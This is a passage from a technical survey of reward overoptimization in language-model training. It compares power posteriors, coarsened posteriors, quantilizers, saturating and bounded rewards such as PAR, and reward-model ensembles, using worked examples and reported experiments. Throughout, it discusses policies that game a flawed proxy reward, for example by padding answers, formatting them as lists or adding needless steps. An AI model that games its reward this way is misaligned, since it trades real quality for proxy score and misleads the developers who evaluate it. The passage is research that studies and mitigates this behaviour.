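They give an example in which the gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the gold reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers, those in the −1 to 1 range, with large errors. They put the limiting gold reward at 0, but it is 1, because the best of these answers need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. Either way, the gold reward does not grow without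 limit.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study a similar effect in problems with checkable answers. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. Incorrect answers score lower on average, but they account for most of the extreme scores because they vary more. By their approximation, the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at about n = 90.

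The tilted policy has the same weakness. Tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1.5λ − 0.625λ²). If half the reference policy's answers are correct, accuracy rises to a peak of 71% at λ = 1.2, returns to 50% at λ = 2.4 and falls to 2% at λ = 4, even though every distribution involved has light tails.

Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in real scores. They used six leading reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but incorrect answers often had higher score variance, and best-of-n accuracy declined in some settings.

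The overall distribution of scores can't reveal this difference, because it mixes correct and incorrect answers. Gui and colleagues tried to predict which combinations of task and reward model would benefit from a limit on n. The average correctness of the highest-scoring answers ranked a combination that would benefit above one that wouldn't 98% of the time. The spread of the highest scores did so only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

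## Does a power posterior prevent overoptimization?

A power posterior can prevent the decline in gold reward, but only by stopping the policy earlier on the same curve. It can't raise the curve's peak, and finding that peak requires gold scores. If the power is applied to beliefs about the reward instead, it preserves more uncertainty, which helps only if the policy uses that uncertainty.

### Counting the evidence for less

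A power posterior multiplies the prior by the likelihood raised to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · likelihood(θ)^η.

Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. For values in between, n independent observations carry as much weight as ηn observations would in the ordinary posterior. Statisticians also call η the learning rate.

A fixed power delays concentration but doesn't change the value on which the posterior concentrates. In the earlier coin example, the log odds in favor of the wrong bias of 0.8 grew by 0.277 nats per flip. A power of 0.1 reduces this to 0.028 nats, so reaching the same log odds takes ten times as many flips.

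Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, derive a power that shrinks as data accumulate. They suppose that the model generated a clean dataset and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted copy. They condition on the KL divergence between the observed and clean data being less than some threshold R, because conditioning on the exact observations would treat the corruption as if the model had generated it. The size of the corruption is unknown, so they give R an exponential distribution with rate α, which has a mean of 1/α nats. They call the result a coarsened posterior.

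The exponential distribution leads to a simple formula. The probability that R exceeds a divergence D is e^(−αD). In a large sample, clean data generated with parameter θ closely match the distribution that θ predicts, so the coarsened posterior is approximately

prior(θ) · exp(−α d(θ)),

where d(θ) is the divergence between the observed distribution and the model's prediction. The ordinary posterior has n in place of α, so it sharpens without limit as data accumulate, while the coarsened one doesn't.

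In smaller samples, the clean data also vary by chance. Miller and Dunson allow for both sources of variation by adding 1/n and 1/α, which gives an effective sample size of

1 / (1/n + 1/α) = n · α/(α + n).

The coarsened posterior is therefore close to a power posterior with η = α/(α + n), and the evidence never counts for more than α observations. With α = 1,250, a thousand observations count as 556 and a million count as 1,248. The derivation is well founded for data with finitely many possible values but heuristic for other data.

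In the main illustration, researchers run an experiment that either succeeds or fails, and they want to know whether its success rate is exactly one half. They give this hypothesis a prior probability of 50% and spread the rest evenly over all other rates. They also expect recording errors to shift the observed rate by about 0.02. Near one half, a shift of ε produces a divergence of about 2ε², or 0.0008 nats here, so they set α to 1/0.0008 = 1,250.

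Suppose the true rate is one half but errors raise the observed rate to 51%. The formulas give the following probabilities for the hypothesis of exactly one half, with an observed rate of 56% for comparison:

| Trials | Ordinary, 51% observed | Coarsened, 51% observed | Ordinary, 56% observed | Coarsened, 56% observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% | 2% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 96% | about 0 | 0.9% |
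| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 96% | about 0 | 0.4% |

With 100,000 trials, one percentage point of corruption drives the ordinary posterior probability of a true hypothesis almost to zero. The coarsened posterior is robust to that corruption, but still assigns the hypothesis a low probability when the observed rate is 56%, well outside the expected error. It learns more slowly, however, and after 1,000 trials with 56% successes the hypothesis still has a 26% probability. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that coarsened posteriors can be too spread out when the model is better than expected.

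Coarsening can also keep a model simple. In another of their examples, the data come from two groups with skewed distributions, but the model fits each group with a bell curve. As the sample grows, the ordinary posterior adds more and more groups to fit the skew, while the coarsened posterior settles on two.

### A power on the posterior over outputs

In the posterior over outputs, the factor exp(λ r̂) acts as the likelihood. Raising it to the power η gives

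π0(y) · exp(λ r̂(y))^η = π0(y) · exp(ηλ r̂(y)),

which is the tilted policy at inverse temperature ηλ. A power of 0.25 therefore has exactly the same effect as making the KL penalty four times as large. For best-of-n, which tilts the proxy ranks by u^(n−1), a power of one third turns best-of-100 into best-of-34.

In the example of plain, thorough and padded answers, the tilted policy at λ = 4 has a mean gold reward of −0.94. A power of 0.25 moves it back to λ = 1, where the mean is 0.41. The best power is about 0.31, which gives λ = 1.25 and a mean of 0.42. Every power gives a policy on the same curve, so none can exceed this maximum.

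A fixed power η doesn't change the limit either, because ηλ still grows with λ and the policy still concentrates on the padded answer. Coarsening prevents this by limiting the effective inverse temperature, which is αλ/(α + λ) with λ in place of n and never exceeds α. If α is 1.25, the policy approaches the peak in mean gold reward from below as λ grows. If α is 4, the mean gold reward still falls to −0.94. Coarsening therefore prevents overoptimization only if α is no larger than the inverse temperature at the peak.

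A power posterior is less useful here than in statistics, where the number of observations is fixed and a statistician with too much misleading evidence needs some way to discount it. In reward optimization, λ plays the role of the number of observations, and the developer can choose a smaller value.

Measurements are broadly consistent with this. Gao and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty acted like stopping PPO earlier. This is a loose check, because PPO often ends up far from the tilted policy and later evidence on the penalty is mixed.

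The limit on the peak applies to each prompt separately, so varying the power between prompts could raise the average gold reward. In an earlier variant of the three-answer example, padded answers had a gold reward of −2 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half. With the same λ for every prompt, the average can't exceed 2. Stopping at λ = 1.25 on the first half and optimizing without limit on the second would raise it to 3.2. But a developer would have to know which half each prompt belonged to, and neither r̂ nor π0 contains that information.

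### How statisticians choose the power

SafeBayes, the method that Grünwald and van Ommen used to repair their regression, chooses η by testing predictions in sequence. For each candidate η, it computes the power posterior from the first i − 1 observations and measures how well the parameter values in that posterior predict observation i. It adds up the prediction losses over all i and keeps the η with the smallest total.

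The loss in SafeBayes is the average of −log p_θ over the posterior, not −log of the averaged forecast. Suppose the posterior over the coin's bias is split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. The averaged forecast is a 50% chance of heads, which loses 0.69 nats on every flip, while the two separate forecasts lose 0.92 nats on average. SafeBayes uses the second figure, so a posterior can't get a good score by mixing models that each predict badly, which is what went wrong in the regression.

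In one version of that experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen fitted polynomials to 100 points, about half of them exactly at zero. SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well, while the ordinary posterior overfitted. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did almost as well as ordinary Bayesian inference.

A Bayesian might prefer to treat η as another unknown and give it a prior. Grünwald and van Ommen tried a method of this kind and found that it discounted the data far too little. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, explain that η can't be estimated jointly with the model's other parameters from the same data, and they learn it from held-out calibration data instead. They also distinguish giving high probability to the pseudo-true parameter from predicting new observations well, because the two goals can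 call for different powers.

Predictive performance is sometimes a poor guide to choosing the power η. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024), McLatchie, Fong and colleagues proved that η has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate-to-large samples, so the best power for prediction is not well defined. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026), one symptom is that a power chosen by cross-validation can shrink towards zero, or can be infinite for some datasets and close to zero for the rest.

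Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested SafeBayes against three other rules:

- Holmes and Walker's rule matches the expected gain in information to the gain that a correct model would give.
- Lyddon and colleagues' rule matches the posterior's large-sample spread to the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data.
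- Syring and Martin's rule resamples the data and adjusts η until 95% credible regions contain the original estimate in 95% of the resamples.

The first test used a model with the wrong standard deviation, like the earlier example in which the model assumed 1 and the truth was 3. The ideal power in that example is (1/3)² = 1/9, which makes the credible interval three times as wide. All four rules worked well when the error was mild. As the error grew, the intervals from SafeBayes and from Holmes and Walker's rule became too narrow, while the other two rules kept coverage close to 95%. In regressions with very uneven noise, only Syring and Martin's rule kept coverage near that level.

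All four failed in a medical example that estimates how much a measurement such as blood pressure must improve before patients report feeling better. Wu and Martin fitted a logistic curve to data that followed a very different curve, and the credible intervals usually missed the true threshold. The power changed the posterior's width but couldn't move it to the right threshold. When they replaced the likelihood with a loss that counts wrong predictions of how patients feel, Syring and Martin's rule achieved 95% coverage, though SafeBayes still fell short.

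None of these rules can find the right λ for a language model, because they all need observations. SafeBayes predicts the next observation, and the others average over a sample or resample it. The posterior over outputs has no observations, only a fixed function, r̂. A developer could apply the rules to the human comparisons used to train r̂, but that would calibrate the posterior over reward functions, not the one over outputs. It would also test only how well the reward model predicts the labellers' choices, so it would miss any bias the labellers share.

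### Finding the peak with gold scores

The missing information is the gold reward for at least some answers. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both proxy and gold scores and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. It then solves for the setting at which the gold reward stops rising, which for a tilt is where the covariance between gold and proxy reaches zero. The developer needs to do this only once and can then use the setting on new prompts without more gold scores.

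HedgeTune can set n for best-of-n sampling or the inverse temperature for its softened version. It also works with what Khalaf and colleagues call best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples and keeps the best answer. If the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, this method stays within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy with the same mean proxy reward. A developer could use it to try many values of λ without retraining the model.

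Khalaf and colleagues tested all three sampling methods with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the reference policy. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped, and scored answers to 800 prompts. When the gold reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. With a suitable temperature, softened best-of-n kept the gold reward at its peak as the number of samples increased, whereas with ordinary best-of-n the gold reward peaked and then fell. When the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best inverse temperature was zero, which leaves the reference policy unchanged.

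In their synthetic experiment, when the proxy was wrong only on the top 5% of answers, softened best-of-n at the best temperature had a gold reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards.

Khalaf and colleagues list the need for gold scores as a main limitation. They suggest using scores from a stronger language model or from a reward model too expensive for routine use, though either could share the proxy's mistakes. They also note that an ordinary search over settings can find a good one. Comparing the gold reward at several settings would avoid the risk, described earlier, of stopping at a lower peak.

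The calibration answers also need to include the proxy's failures. In the three-answer example, padded answers make up 1% of the reference policy's output, so a sample of 200 answers has a 13% chance of containing none. Without any, the gold reward would appear to keep rising with λ, and a developer who trusted the calibration would end up with a policy that always pads.

### Giving the reference policy its own weight

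Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, put a power on the prior as well. Their policy is

π(y) ∝ π0(y)^a · exp(b r̂(y)),

where calibration sets both a and b. This is the exact optimum for a developer who adds (a − 1) log π0(y) to the weighted reward b r̂(y) and keeps the usual KL penalty. With a = 1 it is the ordinary tilted policy. A larger a favors answers that the reference policy already considers likely, while a = 0 ignores the reference policy.

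The second weight can raise the peak because it gives access to policies that aren't on the original curve. In the three-answer example:

| a | b | Plain | Thorough | Padded | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 38% | 55% | 7% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 14% | 82% | 3% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 5 | 9% | 91% | 0.6% | 0.90 |

Increasing *a* makes the rare padded answer even rarer, which allows a stronger tilt towards the thorough one. This works only because the padded answer is rare under the reference policy. If the best answer were rare, increasing *a* would suppress it instead.

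Wang and colleagues first tested the method on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with images. The reference policy was a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that answered 63.4% of questions correctly. The proxy was artificial, and they chose how often it rewarded the right answer. They set a and b using 200 questions and tested the result on the other 4,041.

When the proxy was very accurate, calibration gave the reference policy almost no weight. When the proxy was moderately accurate, calibration used both the proxy and the reference policy. If the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the best b was negative, because an answer that such a proxy rewarded was probably wrong. Wang and colleagues also fixed a at 1 and required b to be nonnegative, which they describe as essentially HedgeTune. With these constraints,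 b fell to zero for proxies at or below 40% accuracy, and the policy went back to the reference.

Their second test used GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and no separate reward model. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 answers per question, and all four scored each answer by its average log-probability per token. Wang and colleagues used 200 questions to learn a weight for each model's score, then selected the answer with the highest weighted score.

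| Model writing the answers | Accuracy without selection | Best of the best-of-n baselines | Calibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement came from selection itself, and calibration added at most 3.4 percentage points. Both tests had known correct answers, so gold scores were easy to obtain. The results don't show how well 200 examples would work for open-ended writing, where each gold score requires careful human judgement and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in the sample.

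### A power on beliefs about the reward

We can also use a power posterior over reward functions, with the Bradley-Terry formula as the likelihood and real comparisons as the data. This is closer to the use statisticians designed it for. With a fixed power η, M comparisons count as ηM, so the posterior still concentrates on the pseudo-true reward as M grows. Coarsening keeps the posterior spread over every reward function that predicts the comparisons almost as well as the pseudo-true reward does.

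The earlier example of two imperfect reward models shows when a power posterior helps. The first model scored a padded answer 1.99 above the alternative, when it should have scored it 1.99 below. The second was right about padding and slightly wrong about ordinary comparisons. Because padded answers were rare in the data, the first had the smaller KL divergence, by 0.0004 nats.

Suppose the two models start out equally likely. The table gives the reward gap between the padded answer and the alternative under three posteriors, first as a mean and then with one standard deviation subtracted as a penalty for uncertainty. The coarsened rows assume unlimited comparisons.

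| Posterior | Probability of the model that is right about padding | Mean gap | Mean gap minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 100,000 comparisons | under 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Coarsened, α = 10,000 | 2% | 1.92 | 1.37 |
| Coarsened, α = 1,000 | 40% | 0.39 | −1.57 |

A policy that maximizes the mean reward will pad its answers in all three cases. Even with α = 1,000, the extra uncertainty changes the outcome only if the policy penalizes it. With α = 10,000, the penalty is too small, so the developer also needs a good guess about the size of the model's error. With a fixed power of 0.1, the model that is right about padding would have a probability of 2% after 100,000 comparisons, but less than 10⁻¹⁷ after a million.

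The method also requires a better reward function among the candidates. If every candidate overrates confident answers by the same amount, they will agree about those answers, and no power will make the posterior uncertain about them.

### Evidence from other kinds of optimization

Bayesian optimization is one way to test whether weaker posteriors lead to better decisions. It searches for the maximum of an unknown function by measuring it at one point, updating a statistical model, and using that model to choose the next point. The model can become overconfident near the best point found so far because the search takes most of its measurements there.

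*Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) raises the likelihood in this model to a power, which has the same effect as assuming noisier measurements. The method lowers the power when prediction errors are larger than they should be under the model, and raises it towards 1 when predictions improve. Li and Luo compared it with ordinary updating on 61 benchmark problems, using four kinds of noise and three rules for choosing the next point. Their method did better on more problems than ordinary updating in nine of the twelve combinations of noise and rule, tied in one and did worse in two.

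The benefit depended on how the rule used uncertainty. It was largest for expected improvement, which scores a point by how likely it is to beat the current best and by how much. With ordinary Gaussian noise, the power posterior did better on 39 problems and worse on 17. The results were even for a rule that puts more weight on large improvements and so already explores widely. In a search for strongly magnetic alloys, the power posterior raised the best value found after 30 steps from 6.21 to 7.26 for expected improvement, but lowered it from 7.44 to 6.77 for the more exploratory rule.

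Li and Luo's error bound also involves a trade-off. A smaller power reduces the part of the bound that comes from noise, but because of another part, very small powers are not always better, since the model then learns too little from each measurement.

These gains may not carry over to reward models. Each step of Bayesian optimization measures the true function, so exploring an uncertain area corrects the model there. Optimizing a language model against a fixed r̂ does not correct r̂. The closest equivalent is to collect new comparisons of the optimized policy's answers and retrain the reward model.

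*Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) found that sharper posteriors did better in Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action. The agents had a posterior over the weights of the network that makes these estimates. The researchers raised the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power 1/T, so a temperature T below 1 made it sharper. Lower temperatures gave higher scores in four simplified Atari games, even in the one for which the researchers had tuned the agent at T = 1. Agents at T = 0, which use only best-fitting weights, also did better on a task designed to require exploration.

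This result doesn't isolate the effect of a power on the likelihood, because the temperature also acted on the prior. Van der Vaart and colleagues suspected the prior, which assumed normally distributed weights, because trained networks had many more extreme weights than a normal distribution would produce. A prior fitted to networks trained on other tasks raised the scores at T = 1 and almost closed the gap in three of the four games. The likelihood was also wrong, since it assumed normally distributed prediction errors and the errors weren't normal in any environment tested. When they used the learned prior and also fitted the likelihood to real errors, agents at T = 1 beat those at T = 0 in three games and learned nothing in the fourth. But all of these agents scored well below agents that used only the learned prior, probably because the more realistic likelihood made training harder.

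## Does coarsening or reshaping the reward help?

Coarsening and reshaping the reward can both help. Some versions raise the peak of the gold reward curve or change where the curve ends, which a power posterior can't do. Treating all high proxy scores as equal limits how far the policy can move, however strongly a developer optimizes. Smooth caps and uncertainty penalties often improve the curve before its end but can leave the same bad end point. None of these methods corrects an error shared by all the highest-scoring answers and all the human labels.

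### Conditioning on a different event

In the earlier sampling procedure for the tilted policy, an answer had to pass λ random tests. A power posterior reduces the number of tests, while coarsening changes the test, much as Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior does.

Suppose the test is whether an answer's proxy score is in the top 1% under the reference policy. Conditioning on passing gives the reference policy restricted to that top 1%. More optimization doesn't change this, because repeating the test on an answer always gives the same outcome.

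A developer can get the same limit from an ordinary optimizer by replacing every score above the 99th percentile, t, with t itself. The top 1% of answers are then tied, and the tilted policy is

π_λ(y) = π0(y) · exp(λ min(r̂(y), t)) / Z(λ).

The tied answers alone contribute 0.01 · exp(λt) to Z(λ), so the tilt can't multiply any answer's probability by more than 100. This has three consequences at every λ:

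- The KL divergence never exceeds log 100, or about 4.6 nats.
- Expected harm, measured by any cost that is never negative, is at most 100 times the reference policy's. A disastrous answer with a probability of one in a million can become no more likely than one in 10,000.
- Scores above t have no influence beyond the tie, so heavy tails there do no damage.

The width of the tied band matters a great deal. The table shows two caps applied to the example of plain, thorough and padded answers, whose gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2.

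| Reward given to the optimizer | Plain | Thorough | Padded | Highest mean gold reward | Limit as λ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | −2 |
| Top 1% tied | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | −2 |
| Top 30% tied | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Tying the proxy scores of the top 30% of answers removes the decline and more than doubles the peak, because the proxy no longer ranks padded answers above thorough ones. Tying the top 1% has no effect here, because padded answers make up all of that 1%. The harm bound still holds, but it allows a hundredfold increase in risk, which is enough to raise a 1% risk to 100%.

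When the proxy is accurate for the highest-scoring outputs, a cap gives up real gains. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Optimization under the cap can't raise the mean reward above 2.67, the mean of the top 1%, while an uncapped policy reaches 5 at 12.5 nats. In the earlier example with a gold reward of y − 0.1y², the cap prevents the decline, but the capped policy ends with a gain of 2.05, below the uncapped policy's peak of 2.5.

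### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed this kind of limited optimization for software agents in general. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from Taylor's research institute, MIRI, describes a "quantilizer" that picks a random action from the top fraction q of a base distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer with the reference policy as its base is the limit of the capped policy above. Taylor showed that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and that no other strategy with this guarantee has a higher expected utility.

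The optimality proof is short. A guarantee that holds for every possible cost must hold for a cost that falls on a single answer, so no answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. The best policy within that limit multiplies the probabilities of the highest-scoring answers by 1/q, starting from the top, until they sum to 1.

Best-of-100 satisfies the same guarantee, since it never multiplies an answer's probability by more than 100. With a standard normal proxy, its mean score is 2.51, slightly below the quantilizer's 2.67. But the guarantee disappears as n grows, while a fixed cap protects the policy however long training continues.

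A quantilizer also gives a lower bound on the gold reward. Let k be the average amount by which the proxy overestimates the gold reward under π0, counting underestimates as zero. Selecting the top fraction q can multiply that average by at most 1/q, so

mean gold reward ≥ mean proxy reward − k/q.

In the three-answer example, the proxy overestimates only the padded answer, by 4, so k is 0.04. The bound is 1.03 − 0.13 = 0.90 for the top 30% and 2 − 4 = −2 for the top 1%, and both equal the exact results. A narrower band raises the first term but increases the possible damage in proportion to 1/q.

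Narrowing the band therefore brings back the familiar rise and fall in gold reward. The mean gold reward is 0.54 for the top 50%, 0.90 for the top 30%, 0.70 for the top 10% and −2 for the top 1%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that a designer must somehow estimate the expected error and choose an acceptable risk. It warns that narrowing the band will seem to improve performance until the system fails, which may happen suddenly.

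A guess about how many scores are corrupt is enough to calculate a sensible range of high-scoring options to choose from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that picks at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, when some states have a true reward of 0 but may appear to have any reward. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share ε of states is corrupt, a threshold of 1 − √ε gives the best guarantee. For ε = 1%, the agent should choose from the top 10%. At worst, a tenth of those states are corrupt and the rest have a true reward of at least 0.9, so the average is at least 0.81. An agent that maximizes observed reward could get 0. The guarantee can be much weaker in environments where the agent must spend time travelling between good states.

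The bound weakens quickly when choices are repeated, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a chatbot draws each of five replies from its top 1%, some conversations can become 100⁵, or ten billion, times as likely as before. That is harmless if each reply does its damage separately, but not if the damage comes from a particular combination of replies. Choosing whole conversations from the top 1% would restore the factor of 100, but each reply would improve much less.

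The base distribution must also be safe. If ordinary actions already have very large good and bad effects that roughly cancel, limiting expected harm to 100 times the ordinary level does not ensure safety. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method is best when some fairly common actions do much better than imitating the base distribution, and that imitation is better otherwise.

### Saturating rewards

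A smooth transformation can reduce the value of very high scores without making them equal. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived one from a Bayesian goal. They call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this has probability σ(r̂(y) − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's reward. Conditioning π0 on the answer being good multiplies each probability by that factor, so the reward for a KL-penalized optimizer should be

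log σ(r̂(y) − r_ref).

With this reward, the likelihood in the posterior over outputs is the predicted probability of an event, unlike exp(λ r̂). At λ = 3, the policy is the reference policy conditioned on three independent people preferring the answer to the reference answer. The predicted probability still comes from the reward model and may be wrong.

The transformed reward rises in step with the raw reward far below the reference, but hardly rises far above it. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At λ = 1, the raw reward multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's under π0 by about ten, while the transformed reward increases that ratio by only 1%. But the transformation preserves the ranking, so the probability still concentrates on the highest-scoring answer as λ goes to infinity. At λ of about 255, the transformed reward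 also multiplies the ratio by about ten.

In the three-answer example, a reference reward of 1 gives transformed rewards of −1.31, −0.69 and −0.31. The mean gold reward peaks at 0.53 instead of 0.42, but still falls towards −2 afterwards. The peak rises because the gap between padded and thorough answers shrinks more than the gap between thorough and plain ones. Such transformations of a single reward don't improve best-of-n results, since best-of-n uses only the ranking.

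Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contain 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 220 million parameters and optimized a small PaLM 2 model with PPO under many KL penalties. For harmlessness, the reference was a canned refusal. For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the initial policy's scores on each prompt. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every KL divergence they tested, as judged by a larger reward model and by a prompted PaLM 2 model. At matched divergence, policies trained on the transformed reward gave fewer answers with very low or very high proxy scores. They also made less use of two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

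The transformation improved results at equal divergence, so it did more than stop the policy earlier. Part of the benefit probably comes from differences between prompts. Training on the raw reward keeps raising scores on prompts where they are already high, while the transformed reward shifts training toward prompts whose answers still score below the reference. This explains why both the reference reward and the log-sigmoid matter. Subtracting the reference reward alone changed nothing, as expected, because it is constant for each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt did worse than the raw reward.

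The transformation is also useful for combining several rewards. If the judgements are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the log probability that an answer is good in every respect. An answer with a 90% chance of being good on each of two measures then scores better than one with chances of 45% and 99%, although their raw rewards have nearly the same sum. Combining rewards this way improved results even at low divergence and in best-of-n, where little overoptimization occurs, so not all of the reported gains come from reducing overoptimization.

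### Bounded rewards in training

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the preference probability σ(r̂(y) − r_ref), averaged over one or more reference answers, as the reward. They call this Preference as Reward (PAR). They argue that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off.

The first experiment used PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on about 33,000 examples. The table shows results after one pass through the data, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rate is against the starting model and is adjusted for answer length.

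| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw proxy reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| One model with the averaged weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping failed completely, but its limits appear to have followed the running mean, so the cap would have risen with the policy's scores. In a separate test of fixed reward ceilings, lower ceilings reduced the proxy reward and improved the win rate, as a larger KL penalty did. This test is the most direct evidence here for giving the top scores the same reward.

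The strong result for rescaling suggests that some of PAR's benefit comes from an effectively larger KL penalty. With a fixed minimum and maximum, rescaling only changes λ, which in theory is the same as increasing that penalty. The table also shows only one late checkpoint, which favours methods that decline slowly. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint, and say its main advantage is a longer period in which a developer can stop training without losing quality. PAR therefore mostly delays or flattens the decline rather than raising the peak.

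The bound's effect on the tilted policy can't fully explain this. The KL coefficient was 0.005, so λ was 200. If one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 98% chance, the optimal policy still multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e², or about 7.4. The effect probably comes from training. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic, and this is consistent with that explanation.

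Tests on other models gave mixed results. Without shaping, the win rate of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fell to zero after about 2,600 steps, while training with PAR remained stable. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar contrast, but a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved steadily with or without PAR. Two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers by hand and preferred the PAR policy's answers in 70.0% and 71.5% of them, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

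Developers use related caps for reasoning models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one method that caps the reward for each reasoning step and another that limits the change in reward between neighbouring steps. Both stop a model from collecting reward by repeating itself or adding unnecessary steps.

Developers can compare reshaped rewards before any training if they have gold scores for samples from the reference policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the exact tilted policy's gain in gold reward is

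Cov(g, exp(λ r̂) / Z(λ)),

with the covariance taken under π0. They suggest using this to choose between reward models, and it works equally well for transformations of one reward. Estimates of the gain in proxy reward usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, but strong tilts needed more. The formula also describes the exact optimum, and their own PPO policies fell well short of it.

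### What disagreement between reward models reveals

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Their disagreement gives a rough estimate of uncertainty, which a developer can subtract from the average score. Suppose five models all give plain answers 0 and thorough answers 1, but give a padded answer 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1. The combined score for the padded answer depends on the rule:

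- The mean is 2, so the policy still ends up padding.
- The mean minus half the variance is 0.
- The minimum is −1.

Under either of the last two rules, the thorough answer scores highest, so the mean gold reward rises to 1 and stays there. If all five models had scored the padded answer 2, every rule would have returned 2 and the ensemble would have changed nothing.

Coste and colleagues tested these three rules with groups of five models trained on the same comparisons, differing only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the data. With best-of-n, they saw no overoptimization under the minimum or the variance penalty, but the mean overoptimized when a quarter of the labels were wrong. All three improved the final gold reward over a typical single model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

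With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of gold reward, whereas a single model needed a penalty 20 times as large. The variance penalty helped by keeping the policy near answers on which the models agreed. With noisy labels, the variance between models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean, but by only 20% when it also penalized variance.

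That setup suited ensembles because the label errors were random. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data for two of its three tasks and reached a more negative conclusion. The team pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

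Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n summarization with the largest models, the summaries they selected beat the initial policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the other ensembles and 85.3% for single models. Under reinforcement learning, scores from a larger reward model eventually fell for many policies trained against single models, but rarely for those trained against the more diverse ensembles. Scores from a prompted PaLM 2 judge, which had not been trained on the same comparisons, showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's scores did.

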